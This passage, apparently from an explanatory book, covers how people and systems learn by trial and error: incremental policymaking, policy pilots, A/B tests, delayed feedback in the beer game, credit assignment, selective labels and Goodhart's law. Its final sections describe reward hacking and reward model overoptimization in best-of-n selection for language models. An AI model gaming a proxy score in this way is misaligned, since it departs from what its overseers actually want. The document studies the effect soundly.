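In both experiments, the participants could rely on the feedback. A timer recorded the wheel's speed automatically, and anyone could see whether an egg had cracked. The results came within about a minute, soon enough to guide the next attempt, and a failure wasted an egg or reduced a student's pay by a few euros at most. Someone testing a new kayak in Arctic water gets feedback that is just as quick and reliable, but if the kayak capsizes, its maker may drown, and nobody can learn from the failure unless someone else saw it.

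## Deciding by small steps in government and business

A government that changes how it funds schools may wait years for the results, and people may still disagree about whether the change worked. It also cannot try a thousand policies and keep the best, as a programmer can with a language model's answers. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials facing complex problems should still work by a kind of trial and error, and that most of them already did.

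### Muddling through

In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official who has to set policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would first list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one to give up for more of another. The official would then list every possible policy, from strict control of all prices to no controls, predict the consequences of each, and choose the one that achieves the most value overall.

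Lindblom thought this was impossible for complex problems, because nobody has enough information, intellect, time or money. He quotes Charles Hitch, who headed the economics division of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In Hitch's experience, a mathematical model could represent most of the factors that affect traffic on the George Washington Bridge, but very few of those that affect a major foreign-policy decision.

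A real official would aim mainly to keep prices level, perhaps with a few other goals. They would compare a handful of familiar policies and rely on what happened after similar small changes in the past. One policy might keep prices steadier but risk more unemployment, so by choosing a policy the official also chooses between values, without having ranked them beforehand. Lindblom called this method "successive limited comparisons".

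The method requires less knowledge because the official has to predict only the consequences of the differences between policies. Under the heading *Succession of Comparisons*, Lindblom gives the example of juvenile crime. Working out how schools, housing, jobs and policing affect it would take a social theory that nobody has. But an official choosing between two slightly different court procedures can look at the results of earlier changes in procedure. The method is a form of hill climbing that starts from the present policy.

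Lindblom also explains how small steps help officials avoid lasting mistakes. Earlier steps provide evidence about the next one, and no step requires a prediction far beyond anyone's experience. Officials can check the prediction behind each step against its result, and they can often correct an error quickly, but not when a technology's effects are irreversible.

### Rivals who notice the damage

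An official who ignores most consequences will sometimes do harm without noticing. In the section of his essay titled *Relevance as Well as Realism*, Lindblom answers that someone else will notice. If every value that one agency neglects is a major concern of another, each value has a "watchdog" that can prevent or repair the damage. For example, no part of the American government planned the distribution of income as a whole. It resulted from the efforts of farm groups, labour unions, school boards, tax authorities and many others, each reacting to what the others did.

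Congress worked similarly. Lindblom's *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) points out that the committees that approved programmes were largely independent of those that funded them. Legislators did not usually weigh a programme's costs against its benefits systematically.

Complaints from rival groups give officials the kind of feedback the baker gets from a taster who names one fault in each bad loaf. Officials don't have to know every group's interests in advance, because a group that loses out will complain. Small steps make this easier because rivals can guess what an agency will do next and have less damage to repair.

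But people who cannot organise may suffer without producing any feedback. Lindblom didn't claim that every interest has a strong enough watchdog, and he accepted that one agency may destroy something valuable before another can act. He argued that central planners also overlook things, and that nobody has the job of noticing what they miss.

### Popper's piecemeal reform

The philosopher Karl Popper had already made a related case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "piecemeal" reform, such as a new tax or a new kind of insurance, with attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. If a piecemeal reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and the reformers can try something else. Popper wanted them to start with the most urgent evils, because people agree more easily on what makes them suffer than on what an ideal society would be like.

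Popper argued that planners who change everything at once can't tell which change caused which result, which is a problem of credit assignment. They also lose feedback, because a sweeping reform upsets so many people that the planners have to ignore most complaints to get anything done, and they end up ignoring the justified ones too. He added in *The Poverty of Historicism* that it is very hard to learn from very big mistakes, since people who have risked many lives on a plan can hardly bear to find fault with it.

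Popper emphasized deliberately looking for errors more than Lindblom did. Lindblom expected groups with an interest in exposing errors to point them out. Both approaches need a society in which people can complain without punishment, so they depend on political freedom as well as on the size of the steps.

### A bad place to start

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that small steps work only when the results of present policy are already broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them are changing much. A country whose schools fail most of its children gains little from a slight improvement on last year's policy. Dror also objected, according to Harding University's *Incrementalism and Implementation*, that small changes may fall behind growing demands. He feared that officials would use Lindblom's theory as a scientific excuse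 for inertia.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) pointed out that many small decisions follow from a few large ones. American defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national income at the start of the Korean War and stayed near that level after the war ended. Later budgets changed little from year to year only because an earlier decision had set the level. Etzioni also argued that bargaining between groups favours the powerful, and that small steps with no overall direction may lead back to where they began.

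Etzioni proposed an alternative called mixed scanning, which he compared to a weather satellite with two cameras. One camera covers the whole sky in little detail, and the other photographs whatever seems worth examining up close. A government would occasionally make a rough survey of very different policies, choose a direction, and then proceed by small steps, like a hill climber who takes a quick look at distant hills before starting to climb. But to make even a rough survey, officials would have to predict how unfamiliar policies would work, which Lindblom thought they could not do.

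Lindblom had conceded part of this from the start. In the essay's last part, *Successive Comparison as a System*, he admits that officials may overlook excellent policies because none of their past steps suggests them, and that policies will continue to be "as foolish as they are wise".

He replied more fully in 1979, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*. He argued that a quick series of small changes can transform a society sooner than rare large ones, which take years to agree on. Ten yearly increases of 5% raise a budget by 63%, more than a single increase of 50% at the end of the decade. He blamed the slow pace of American policy on a political system in which so many people could veto a change of any size. He also recommended adding broad, speculative and even utopian thinking to the analysis of small steps.

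The reply deals well with the complaint about speed but less well with the problem of local optima, because taking small steps faster doesn't help when every first step makes things worse. Sweden could not have moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right gradually, so in 1967 it switched everyone at once. Few policies are as clear-cut, but some reforms of pensions or health insurance also work only if several parts change together.

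Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism: Dead yet Flourishing* (2015) argues that Lindblom's criticism of full analysis has held up well and that evidence about the limits of individual minds has strengthened it. Lindblom's alternative has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its individual rules of thumb are still widely used, often together with calculations of the best option, which he associated with full analysis.

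### Forty years of policy trials in China

A government can also learn from small steps by trying a policy in a few places before extending it to the whole country. China has done this on a very large scale. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2025) gathered 19,812 government documents and built a database of 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started since 1980.

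A trial in a few places is a good guide to the whole country only if those places are typical. The 2021 version of Wang and Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* reports that in more than 80% of the experiments, the places chosen were more economically developed than average. It attributes much of this to conflicting incentives at different levels of government.

Local politicians also put extra effort and resources into making the trials succeed, and they couldn't keep this up once the policy applied everywhere. According to the Cato Institute's summary, a trial that gives local politicians a special reason to try hard makes the policy look better than it is.

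An invented example shows how the two distortions combine. Suppose a policy raises incomes by 3% in the richer half of the country and by 1% in the poorer half, or 2% on average. If the ministry tests it only in richer places, and extra effort there adds another percentage point, the trials will show a gain of 4%, twice the true average. Testing it in 100 such places instead of 10 would cut random error to about a third, but this would only bring the result closer to 4%.

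A ministry could allow for this by discounting results from rich or unusually keen places, but Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully do so. It also seems to have mistaken luck for good policy. For example, lower interest rates raise land values and so help places that sell land, and the government did not clearly separate such windfalls from the effects of the policy a place was testing. When policies went national, the places that most resembled the trial sites gained the most, so the process tended to favour richer regions.

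Ministries may still have good reasons to begin trials in a favourable place, since a policy that fails there will probably fail elsewhere too. But a success there shows only that the policy can work under good conditions. The findings are also a problem for Lindblom's theory, because the local officials who saw most clearly how much extra effort had gone into a trial had little reason to mention it.

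### Teaching founders to form theories

Founders have to change course as they learn what customers want, and business schools often teach them to collect feedback and adjust. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, published in 2020, tested whether founders do better if they also learn to reason about the feedback. The original trial had 116 Italian start-ups, all given ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. The researchers randomly chose some of the start-ups and taught their founders to work like scientists.

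*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three new ones, for a total of 759 firms. The treatment and control groups learned the same methods, such as interviews, surveys and experiments, and each instructor taught both groups. Founders in the control group could use the methods however they liked. Those in the treatment group had to write down a theory of why customers would value their product, derive predictions from it, design tests of those predictions, and revise the theory in light of the results.

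For example, a London founder who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved. He predicted that advertising solutions would work better than advertising products, and tested this by presenting some memory cards as the right choice for particular devices. Those cards sold much better than the others, and memory cards grew to a third of his business. Founders in the control group could have run the same test, but his theory gave him a reason to think of it and an idea of what to do with the rest of his stock if it worked.

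Research assistants then interviewed the founders about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and 9 months in London. The table gives the estimated effects of the extra training.

| Trial | Firms | Share that closed the project | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | +€3,254 |
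| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | +€6,999 |

The extra training most clearly led founders to give up more often. About a third of all the firms closed their projects, and the training raised the probability of closing by 9.8 percentage points. It also brought closures forward by nearly three weeks on average.

The original trial had found that trained founders made radical changes to their customers or product more often, but the new trials did not confirm this. In the combined data, the training barely affected the average number of such changes. It made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two.

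Camuffo and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. A founder estimates the current idea's chance of success and commits to it if that chance is above some threshold. Otherwise, the founder estimates the next idea's chance, and switches if it is above the threshold or quits if it isn't. With a threshold of 60%, a founder who gives the current idea a 40% chance will switch if the next idea's chance is 70% and quit if it is 50%. Training might raise founders' estimates for the next idea by helping them look in better places, but it might also raise the threshold by making them more aware of what can go wrong. The increase in closures suggests that the higher threshold had more effect. The researchers worked out this explanation after seeing the results, so the trials do not test it.

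We can't be sure that more closures are good. Closing a hopeless project saves money and years of work, but nobody knows how the closed projects would have done, and some founders may have talked themselves out of good ideas.

Revenue would be better evidence, and trained founders earned about €7,000 more on average. But most of the firms were very young, many had no revenue, and the most successful earned €1.49 million. With about 380 firms in each group, that one firm raised its group's average by roughly €3,900, more than half of the estimated difference. Of the four separate trials, only the one in Turin showed a statistically significant gain in revenue.

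The training also changed founders' reasoning only slightly, by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Many of the same researchers ran all four trials, and these trials are the only replication in FORRT's register of repeated studies. There is therefore good evidence that some instruction in forming and testing theories changes when founders stop and how often they switch, but weaker evidence on whether they end up with better businesses.

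### Most ideas fail

Companies with popular websites can run far more trials than a founder can. In an online controlled experiment, or A/B test, a computer randomly shows some users the current version of a page and others a changed version, then compares how the two groups behave. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on these tests by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, lists Amazon, Google and Netflix among the many companies that rely on them. Because chance alone decides who sees which version, a large enough difference between the groups can be attributed to the change. This solves the credit assignment problem the baker had in the warm kitchen.

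The tests also show how well experts predict. Companies usually build a feature because someone believes it will help, so the share of features that do help shows how often such beliefs are right. Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were supposed to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made it worse. Microsoft reported a similar figure on its Bing blog in 2013 and said that a smaller share of ideas improved its search engine, which engineers had already improved many times. Kohavi has put Bing's failure rate at 80% to 90%.

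Despite these figures, the experts may do better than chance. Nobody tested a comparable set of random changes, but most random changes to a search engine's code would break it, so even a success rate of one in ten may reflect a good deal of knowledge. The rate at Bing was also low partly because the easy improvements had already been made. The tests do show that experts can't reliably tell which of their own plausible ideas will work.

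Kohavi and colleagues report that in 2012 someone at Bing suggested lengthening the headlines of advertisements by adding the first line of the text below. Nobody thought the idea was important, so it sat on a list for months and almost went untested. When an engineer finally tried it, it raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without noticeably harming the measures of users' experience.

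An idea can win a test without being an improvement. GrowthBook, which sells testing software, estimates in *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long Term Growth* that about 10% of experiments succeed at a typical organisation. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good. With the usual settings, a test detects 80% of good ideas and wrongly identifies 2.5% of the rest as improvements. The company will see 80 real successes and about 22 false positives, so roughly one in five of its winners is worthless. If a third of its ideas were good, only 6% of its winners would be worthless.

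Weak language models had the same problem with flawed tests, but here the company can easily reduce it by repeating the test on all its winners. A useless headline that won by luck will probably lose the second time, whereas a program that passes a poor test will pass it again. If the company keeps only the ideas that win twice, it can expect to have 64 good ones and fewer than one bad one. Repeating the test won't help if the company measures the wrong thing, such as clicks when it wants satisfied users.

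### How much reasoning a trial needs

The founders and the engineers at Bing differ most in how many trials they can afford. A common rule for planning an A/B test gives the number of users needed in each group as

16p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the share of users who now buy something and d is the smallest change in that share that the company wants to detect. If 5% of users buy and the company wants to notice a rise to 5.25%, it needs about 122,000 users in each group.

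A large search engine can easily meet that requirement for thousands of ideas. Most of them fail, but this does little harm because each failure reaches few users and ends quickly. A founder with 1,000 visitors can put only 500 in each group, and by the same formula will miss most improvements smaller than a rise from 5% to about 9%. The founder therefore has to choose a few bold ideas whose effects would be large enough to detect, and a theory of what customers want can help with that choice.

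More insight into which policies would work might have helped the Chinese ministries, but they also needed to work out how far the results of a trial in a rich and ambitious city would apply to the rest of the country. Choosing the sites by lottery would have removed the bias towards richer places, but it would not have stopped local politicians from making a special effort because they knew the ministry was watching. Online experiments mostly avoid this problem because they don't depend on politicians with careers to advance.

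## Feedback that is late, tangled or missing

Random assignment lets the people running a search engine learn which change caused a result, and they get the result within days or weeks. Most searchers get feedback that is later, harder to trace to a cause, or incomplete. Delay can lead to overcorrection as well as slow the search, because a searcher who keeps acting while waiting for results may correct the same error several times.

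### Why late corrections overshoot

Suppose the water in a shower is 10 degrees too cold. At each step, the bather turns the tap far enough to remove 80% of the error they feel. If the water takes a step or two to travel from the tap to the shower head, the bather is responding to an old setting. The table shows how far the tap's setting is from the right one, in degrees of water temperature.

| Step | No delay | One step of delay | Two steps of delay |
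|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | +6 | +6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +7.6 | +14 |
| 4 | 0 | +2.8 | +15.6 |
| 5 | 0 | −3.3 | +10.8 |
| 6 | 0 | −5.5 | −0.4 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.9 | −12.9 |
| 8 | 0 | +1.5 | −21.5 |

With two steps of delay, the bather feels the same cold water three times and adds 8 degrees each time, for a total of 24 when 10 would have been enough. The bather then overcorrects for the hot water in the same way, and each swing is wider than the last. The next hot swing peaks at 32 degrees too hot. With one step of delay, the swings shrink slowly.

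In general, if a searcher corrects by a fraction g of the error seen d steps ago, the error settles only if g is above zero and below

2·cos(dπ/(2d + 1)).

*The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) credits this rule to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-step delay, 0.62 with two steps and 0.15 with ten. The bather's correction of 0.8 is therefore safe with no delay or a one-step delay, but not with two. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe correction. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same limit for neural networks that learn from out-of-date measurements of their errors. In a test on a small statistical problem, learning became unstable at about the correction size the formula predicts.

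Smaller corrections prevent the swings but take longer. With two steps of delay, a bather who never wants to overshoot can correct by at most 4/27 (about 15%) of the error at each step, and needs nine steps to get within one degree. Even a very simple world model, such as knowing about the delay in the pipe, saves most of these trials, because the bather can make one 10-degree correction and wait.

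### The beer game

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working paper behind a well-known 1989 article, tested whether people allow for corrections already on their way. Sterman used the Beer Distribution Game, which teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had developed for management students. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the customer below and decides how much to order from the supplier above. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players try to keep the team's total costs low, but they may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

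The public's demand changes only once, from four cases of beer a week to eight in the fifth week. Yet in all eleven games that Sterman analysed, orders and stocks swung widely. Stocks ran out, players ordered more and more, and then the beer arrived all at once. The swings grew from the retailer up to the factory, where orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. The true gap may be larger, because Sterman had to leave out games with bookkeeping errors, which tended to have the highest costs.

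To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted their orders to a formula:

order = expected sales + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order).

The share of any shortage that the player tries to make up each week is a, and the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account is b. The best value of both is 1. The players' average value of b was 0.34, so on average they ignored about two-thirds of the beer they had on order. Only five of the 44 took more than two-thirds of it into account. One factory manager ignored all of it and ordered 65% of the shortage three weeks in a row before any of the beer arrived. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and it later had 69 unwanted cases in stock. Sterman compares ordering this way to a hungry diner ordering another meal every time the waiter passes.

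Players who made this mistake generally didn't notice it afterwards. When Sterman asked players to sketch the public's demand, most drew a large rise followed by a collapse. They thought customers had caused the swings, and many said better forecasts would help. But even a perfect forecast of demand would not have stopped players from reordering beer they had already ordered.

In a later experiment by Croson and Donohue, letting players see one another's stocks reduced the swings but did not remove them, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

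### What players learn from practice

Sterman's players had only one game to learn from. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) gave 122 people, mostly MIT management students, five attempts at another simulation. Each attempt covered ten years in the life of a new product. Every quarter the player set a price and a target for production capacity, which took a year on average to build. Sales grew as buyers told their friends about the product, and fell once nearly everyone who wanted it had it. Between attempts, the researchers changed how strongly word of mouth drove sales and how soon buyers needed a replacement.

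The researchers compared the players with a naive rule that projected recent sales growth forward and added a fixed margin to costs. The rule did not account for the market filling up, but it still earned more than the player in 87% of attempts. Where word of mouth was strongest and replacements were rarest, players lost $121 million on average, while the rule made $229 million. One player vowed three times in their notes never to add capacity again, then set a target of five million units, nearly twice the most that customers ever ordered in a quarter.

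Players improved, from an average of 13% of the rule's profit on the first attempt to 63% on the fifth, but they got no better at handling strong word of mouth. Their decisions suggest that they had learned roughly how big the market would become and built for that size from the start, giving less weight to current demand as they gained experience. This worked because the pool of potential buyers was the same every time, so it would be of little use to a manager launching a different product.

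Fu and Gonzalez, in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their 20 participants played the distributor in the beer game 20 times, making over a thousand decisions each. Average costs fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the last. Half the players thought aloud during these three games. In the last, they mentioned beer already on order about three times as often as in the first, and they had begun to plan for changes in demand. A second group, which saw only the information that mattered for the decision, had costs of 218 in the first game, but its advantage had disappeared by about the tenth.

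The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since players improved in both, but the players practised on different kinds of system. In Fu and Gonzalez's games, demand always rose and fell in the same order, though the timing shifted by up to two weeks, and computers played the other positions and passed orders on without exaggerating them. Paich and Sterman's players had only a quarter as many attempts, the market behaved differently each time, and cutting prices made the boom and the crash worse. Practice can evidently teach people to allow for a delay when they face the same system often enough. We don't know whether Fu and Gonzalez's players could have managed a less familiar system, because they never faced one.

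*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models playing all four positions in the game with student teams. Without any special preparation, a small model, Qwen-3 4B, had 77% lower costs than the students. But in 30 games with identical demand, its costs averaged 1,585 and once reached 2,847. Its orders varied most at the distributor and the factory, as people's do, and they still varied when the public bought exactly four cases every week. Taking the most common of 100 answers for each order didn't help, because the model kept making the same kinds of mistake, such as overlooking beer it had ordered but not yet received.

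Long and colleagues then trained the model on the costs its orders produced in simulated games with randomly varying demand. When they tested it on the standard pattern, average costs fell to 952 and the worst game cost 1,353. So the training carried over to a new pattern of demand, though not to a new game. Training worked best when each order was judged only by the costs that position ran up from that week onwards. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on its own costs alone, the extreme orders continued.

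### Sharing out the credit for a long sequence

Choosing which costs to count against which order is a form of credit assignment. The problem is harder when the only result comes at the end. A chess player who loses after forty moves knows that something went wrong, but the loss doesn't show where. The thirtieth move may have been a blunder, or the position may already have been hopeless by then.

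*Learning in Temporally Complex Problems* introduces the problem with chess, then studies it using simulated learners in a maze of 64 places. We can picture the maze as six on/off switches, with one place for each combination. The learner flips one switch at a time and gets a reward only when it reaches the right combination. This is like Ashby's single lamp, except that the learner recognises places it has been before and repeats the journey many times, each from a random starting place.

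The learner keeps a value for every possible step from every place, starting at zero. After each step it updates the value by the rule

new value = 0.2 × old value + 0.8 × (reward + 0.9 × value of the next step).

The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. On the first successful journey, only the last step earns a reward, and its value rises to 0.8. If the next journey follows the same route, the value of the step before it rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58. On the third journey, the value of the step before that rises to about 0.41. Credit therefore spreads backwards one step per journey, and a learner needs many journeys to learn which early steps are good. After 99 journeys, the simulated learners took 6.6 steps on average to reach the goal, about twice the length of the shortest possible route.

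The study also gave learners outside knowledge as clues, each correctly identifying which switch to flip at one particular place. Learners needed 3.0 steps with a clue at every place except the goal, but 199.5 with a single clue. Learners with any number of clues from one to 23 did worse than those with none.

This odd result arose because reaching a clue was worth as much to the learners as reaching the goal, so they learned to make detours to clues. In a smaller maze with three switches, a learner one step from the goal could walk away from it to visit a clue in the opposite corner, and arrive after five steps. Clues close to the goal did much less harm, because a detour to one also brought the learner near the goal.

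The penalty disappeared when a clue was worth a quarter as much as the goal or less. It therefore depends on the rather extreme assumption that the learner values a clue just as highly however often it passes it. Most people would become suspicious well before two hundred steps. A milder version of the mistake seems plausible in, for example, a firm that rewards each department for following a good procedure whether or not the product ever reaches a customer. The study suggests that such a firm should let people explore a problem on their own first and add partial advice later, when they can see where it leads.

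### The option nobody tries again

These learners eventually got feedback, but searchers can also miss it because of their own choices. People stop trying options that have disappointed them, so they learn nothing more about those options. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, or on a cold one either.

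Imagine a hundred bakers whose usual flour gives a good loaf 60% of the time. Each tries a new flour that gives a good loaf 70% of the time, but goes back to the old flour as soon as the new one's success rate falls below 60%. On average, 30 of them get a bad first loaf and stop. Another 21 stop after a good loaf and then a bad one, because their success rate is now 50%. After two loaves, more than half the bakers have given up the better flour, and they won't learn that it was better because they never use it again.

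If the new flour were worse than the old one, the baker could make the opposite mistake and overrate it after a lucky start. That mistake tends to correct itself, because the baker keeps using the flour. Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that learners who drop disappointing options correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends the argument to people who keep choosing a disappointing option, but less often. They correct their low opinion of it more slowly than they would a high one.

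Learners are most likely to drop options with variable results, since these are the most likely to start badly. Someone who learns by trial and error may therefore end up with safe and familiar choices without disliking risk. Denrell and March reinterpret much apparent caution and resistance to change in this way. Denrell has since applied the idea to discrimination. A manager who has a bad experience with the first person hired from some group may avoid hiring others from it, and so never meet the people who would have changed the manager's mind.

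Patience reduces the effect. The bakers would do better if they agreed beforehand to bake twenty loaves with the new flour, and the players in the slot machine simulations did better when they changed their beliefs slowly. But a searcher can only be patient if it can withstand a run of bad results.

### The loans a bank never makes

An option that is never tried gives no feedback. A bank that turns down a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a system learns from, and the bank's own decisions determine which applicants get one.

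Suppose a bank earns €100 on each loan that is repaid and loses €900 on each one that isn't, so it breaks even if 90% of borrowers repay. Out of 1,000 applicants, it accepts 600 because it expects 95% of them to repay, and rejects the other 400 because it expects only 80% of them to. A year later, 570 of the 600 have repaid, as the bank predicted.

If the bank is right about the other 400, lending to them would have lost an average of €100 each, so rejecting them saved €40,000. But if 94% of them would have repaid, the loans would have earned an average of €40 each, so the bank gave up €16,000 and turned away 376 people who would have paid it back. Its records are the same in both cases. If it lent by the same rule for another ten years, the bank would learn more precisely how accepted applicants behave, but nothing about the rest. It can find out only by lending to some people it expects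 to lose money on.

The bank can also misjudge the applicants it rejects by generalizing from those it accepts. Suppose a loan officer interviews the 400 and approves the 50 most convincing, and 49 of them repay. The other 350 might repay at a lower rate than 98%, because the officer chose the 50 for qualities that the others may lack and that don't appear on the application form. If the officer had chosen the 50 by lottery, their repayment rate would be a much better guide to the rest.

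Missing results also make past decisions hard to reverse. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who learns more with every opportunity accepted, but whose information falls back to a starting level after each rejection. In this model, two decision-makers with the same abilities can judge the same opportunity differently because of what they accepted before. Loan applicants face the same problem, since someone who has never had a loan has no record of repaying one.

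### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" if it provides accurate and reliable feedback, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or biased (Learning Spy, *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, 2015). Weather forecasting is kind, because a forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow soon knows whether it rained, and the forecast doesn't affect the rain.

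One of Hogarth's wicked cases is an early twentieth-century New York doctor, whom the physician Lewis Thomas described in his memoirs. The doctor was famous for detecting typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. He diagnosed it by feeling their tongues, and he went from bed to bed without washing his hands, so he was probably infecting them. He got plenty of prompt feedback, and it repeatedly seemed to confirm his skill.

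A later paper by Hogarth and two colleagues calls an environment kind if the setting in which people learn closely matches the one in which they use what they have learned, and wicked if it doesn't (abstract quoted in Brooker, 2019, *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*). The bank's environment is wicked by this definition, even though its repayment records are perfectly accurate, because the bank learns from the people it accepted but has to make decisions about everyone who applies. The Chinese ministries that tested policies in prosperous places and then applied them everywhere had a similar mismatch.

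Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds, spent years discussing when to trust an expert's intuition and agreed on two conditions in a joint 2009 article. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert observes predicts what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters usually meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares or forecast distant political events fail the first, so no amount of practice makes them reliable. Someone whose decisions do harm that takes decades to appear may fail the second, even if the connection is regular.

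The beer game fully meets the first condition, since beer on order always arrives. Players fail at first because one game gives them too little practice and because the result of each order is mixed with the results of several others. Quick feedback has to show the effects of the decision being judged. Paich and Sterman's players saw complete and accurate figures every quarter, but each quarter's figures reflected decisions made over the past year or more.

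Kahneman and Klein also warned against relying on an expert's confidence instead of checking the two conditions. People feel confident when their predictions keep coming true and nothing they see contradicts them. The doctor on his rounds had that experience, and so would a bank that correctly predicted that 95% of its borrowers would repay and saw no results for anyone else.

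## When the measure of success comes apart from the goal

A searcher can get quick, accurate results for every trial and still go wrong if the results measure something other than the goal. For example, the height of a loaf is a reasonable proxy for its taste at first, because well-risen bread tends to be good. But a baker who keeps choosing recipes by height will eventually find one that produces tall bread that doesn't taste good.

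This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) dates the usual wording to 1996 and traces many of the key ideas to a 1969 paper by Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind "blind variation and selective retention".

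### Why comparing more candidates makes it worse

At an auction where every bidder has estimated what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also affects anyone who picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. The winner is probably good, but its score is probably too high, and the error is likely to grow with the number of candidates.

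Suppose a baker's loaves average 50 points in true quality, and about two-thirds of them fall between 40 and 60. A taster scores each loaf with a random error typically as large as the differences between loaves. The second and third columns of the table show what happens when the baker keeps the highest-scoring loaf.

| Loaves compared | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's true quality when judged by height |
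|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 59 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 0 |

The taster overrates the winner by 11 points on average with ten loaves, and by 23 with a thousand. But the winner's true quality also keeps rising, so random error makes the score misleading without making further search harmful. According to a formula in Gao and colleagues' paper, if quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that is real equals the variance of the quality divided by the variance of the score. Here that share is half, however many loaves there are.

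The last column shows a different kind of error. Height now matches quality perfectly, except that one loaf in a hundred has risen around a huge air pocket, which makes it taller than any sound loaf but worthless. These hollow loaves are false positives, like the faulty programs that pass a small set of tests, and the baker picks one whenever there is one in the batch. The chance of at least one hollow loaf is 10% among ten loaves and 63% among a hundred, and among a thousand it is almost certain. The baker therefore does best by comparing only eight loaves.

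Some errors in a score do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. If a ruler adds two centimetres to the height of every loaf, the tallest loaf still measures tallest. Errors matter when they favour the candidates that the search is most likely to choose.

### The over-optimisation curve

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when a search relies heavily on a reward model's score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to reproduce its choices between pairs of answers. A language model then wrote n answers to each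 request, a small reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the large one scored that answer.

The true score first rose with n and then fell, even though the small model's own score kept rising. The researchers described the curve using

d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The quantity d measures how far choosing the best of n moves the answers away from those the language model usually gives. The gain in true score was close to

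d(α − βd).

Here α describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β describes how strongly the errors eventually counteract that improvement. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration.

| Answers compared (n) | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

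The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), or 2.5, which is about 1,400 answers. With these numbers, it then declines slowly, because d grows so slowly as the number of answers increases, and it would vanish only after about 200 billion answers. Stopping at a hundred answers also loses little, since they already provide 94% of the maximum gain.

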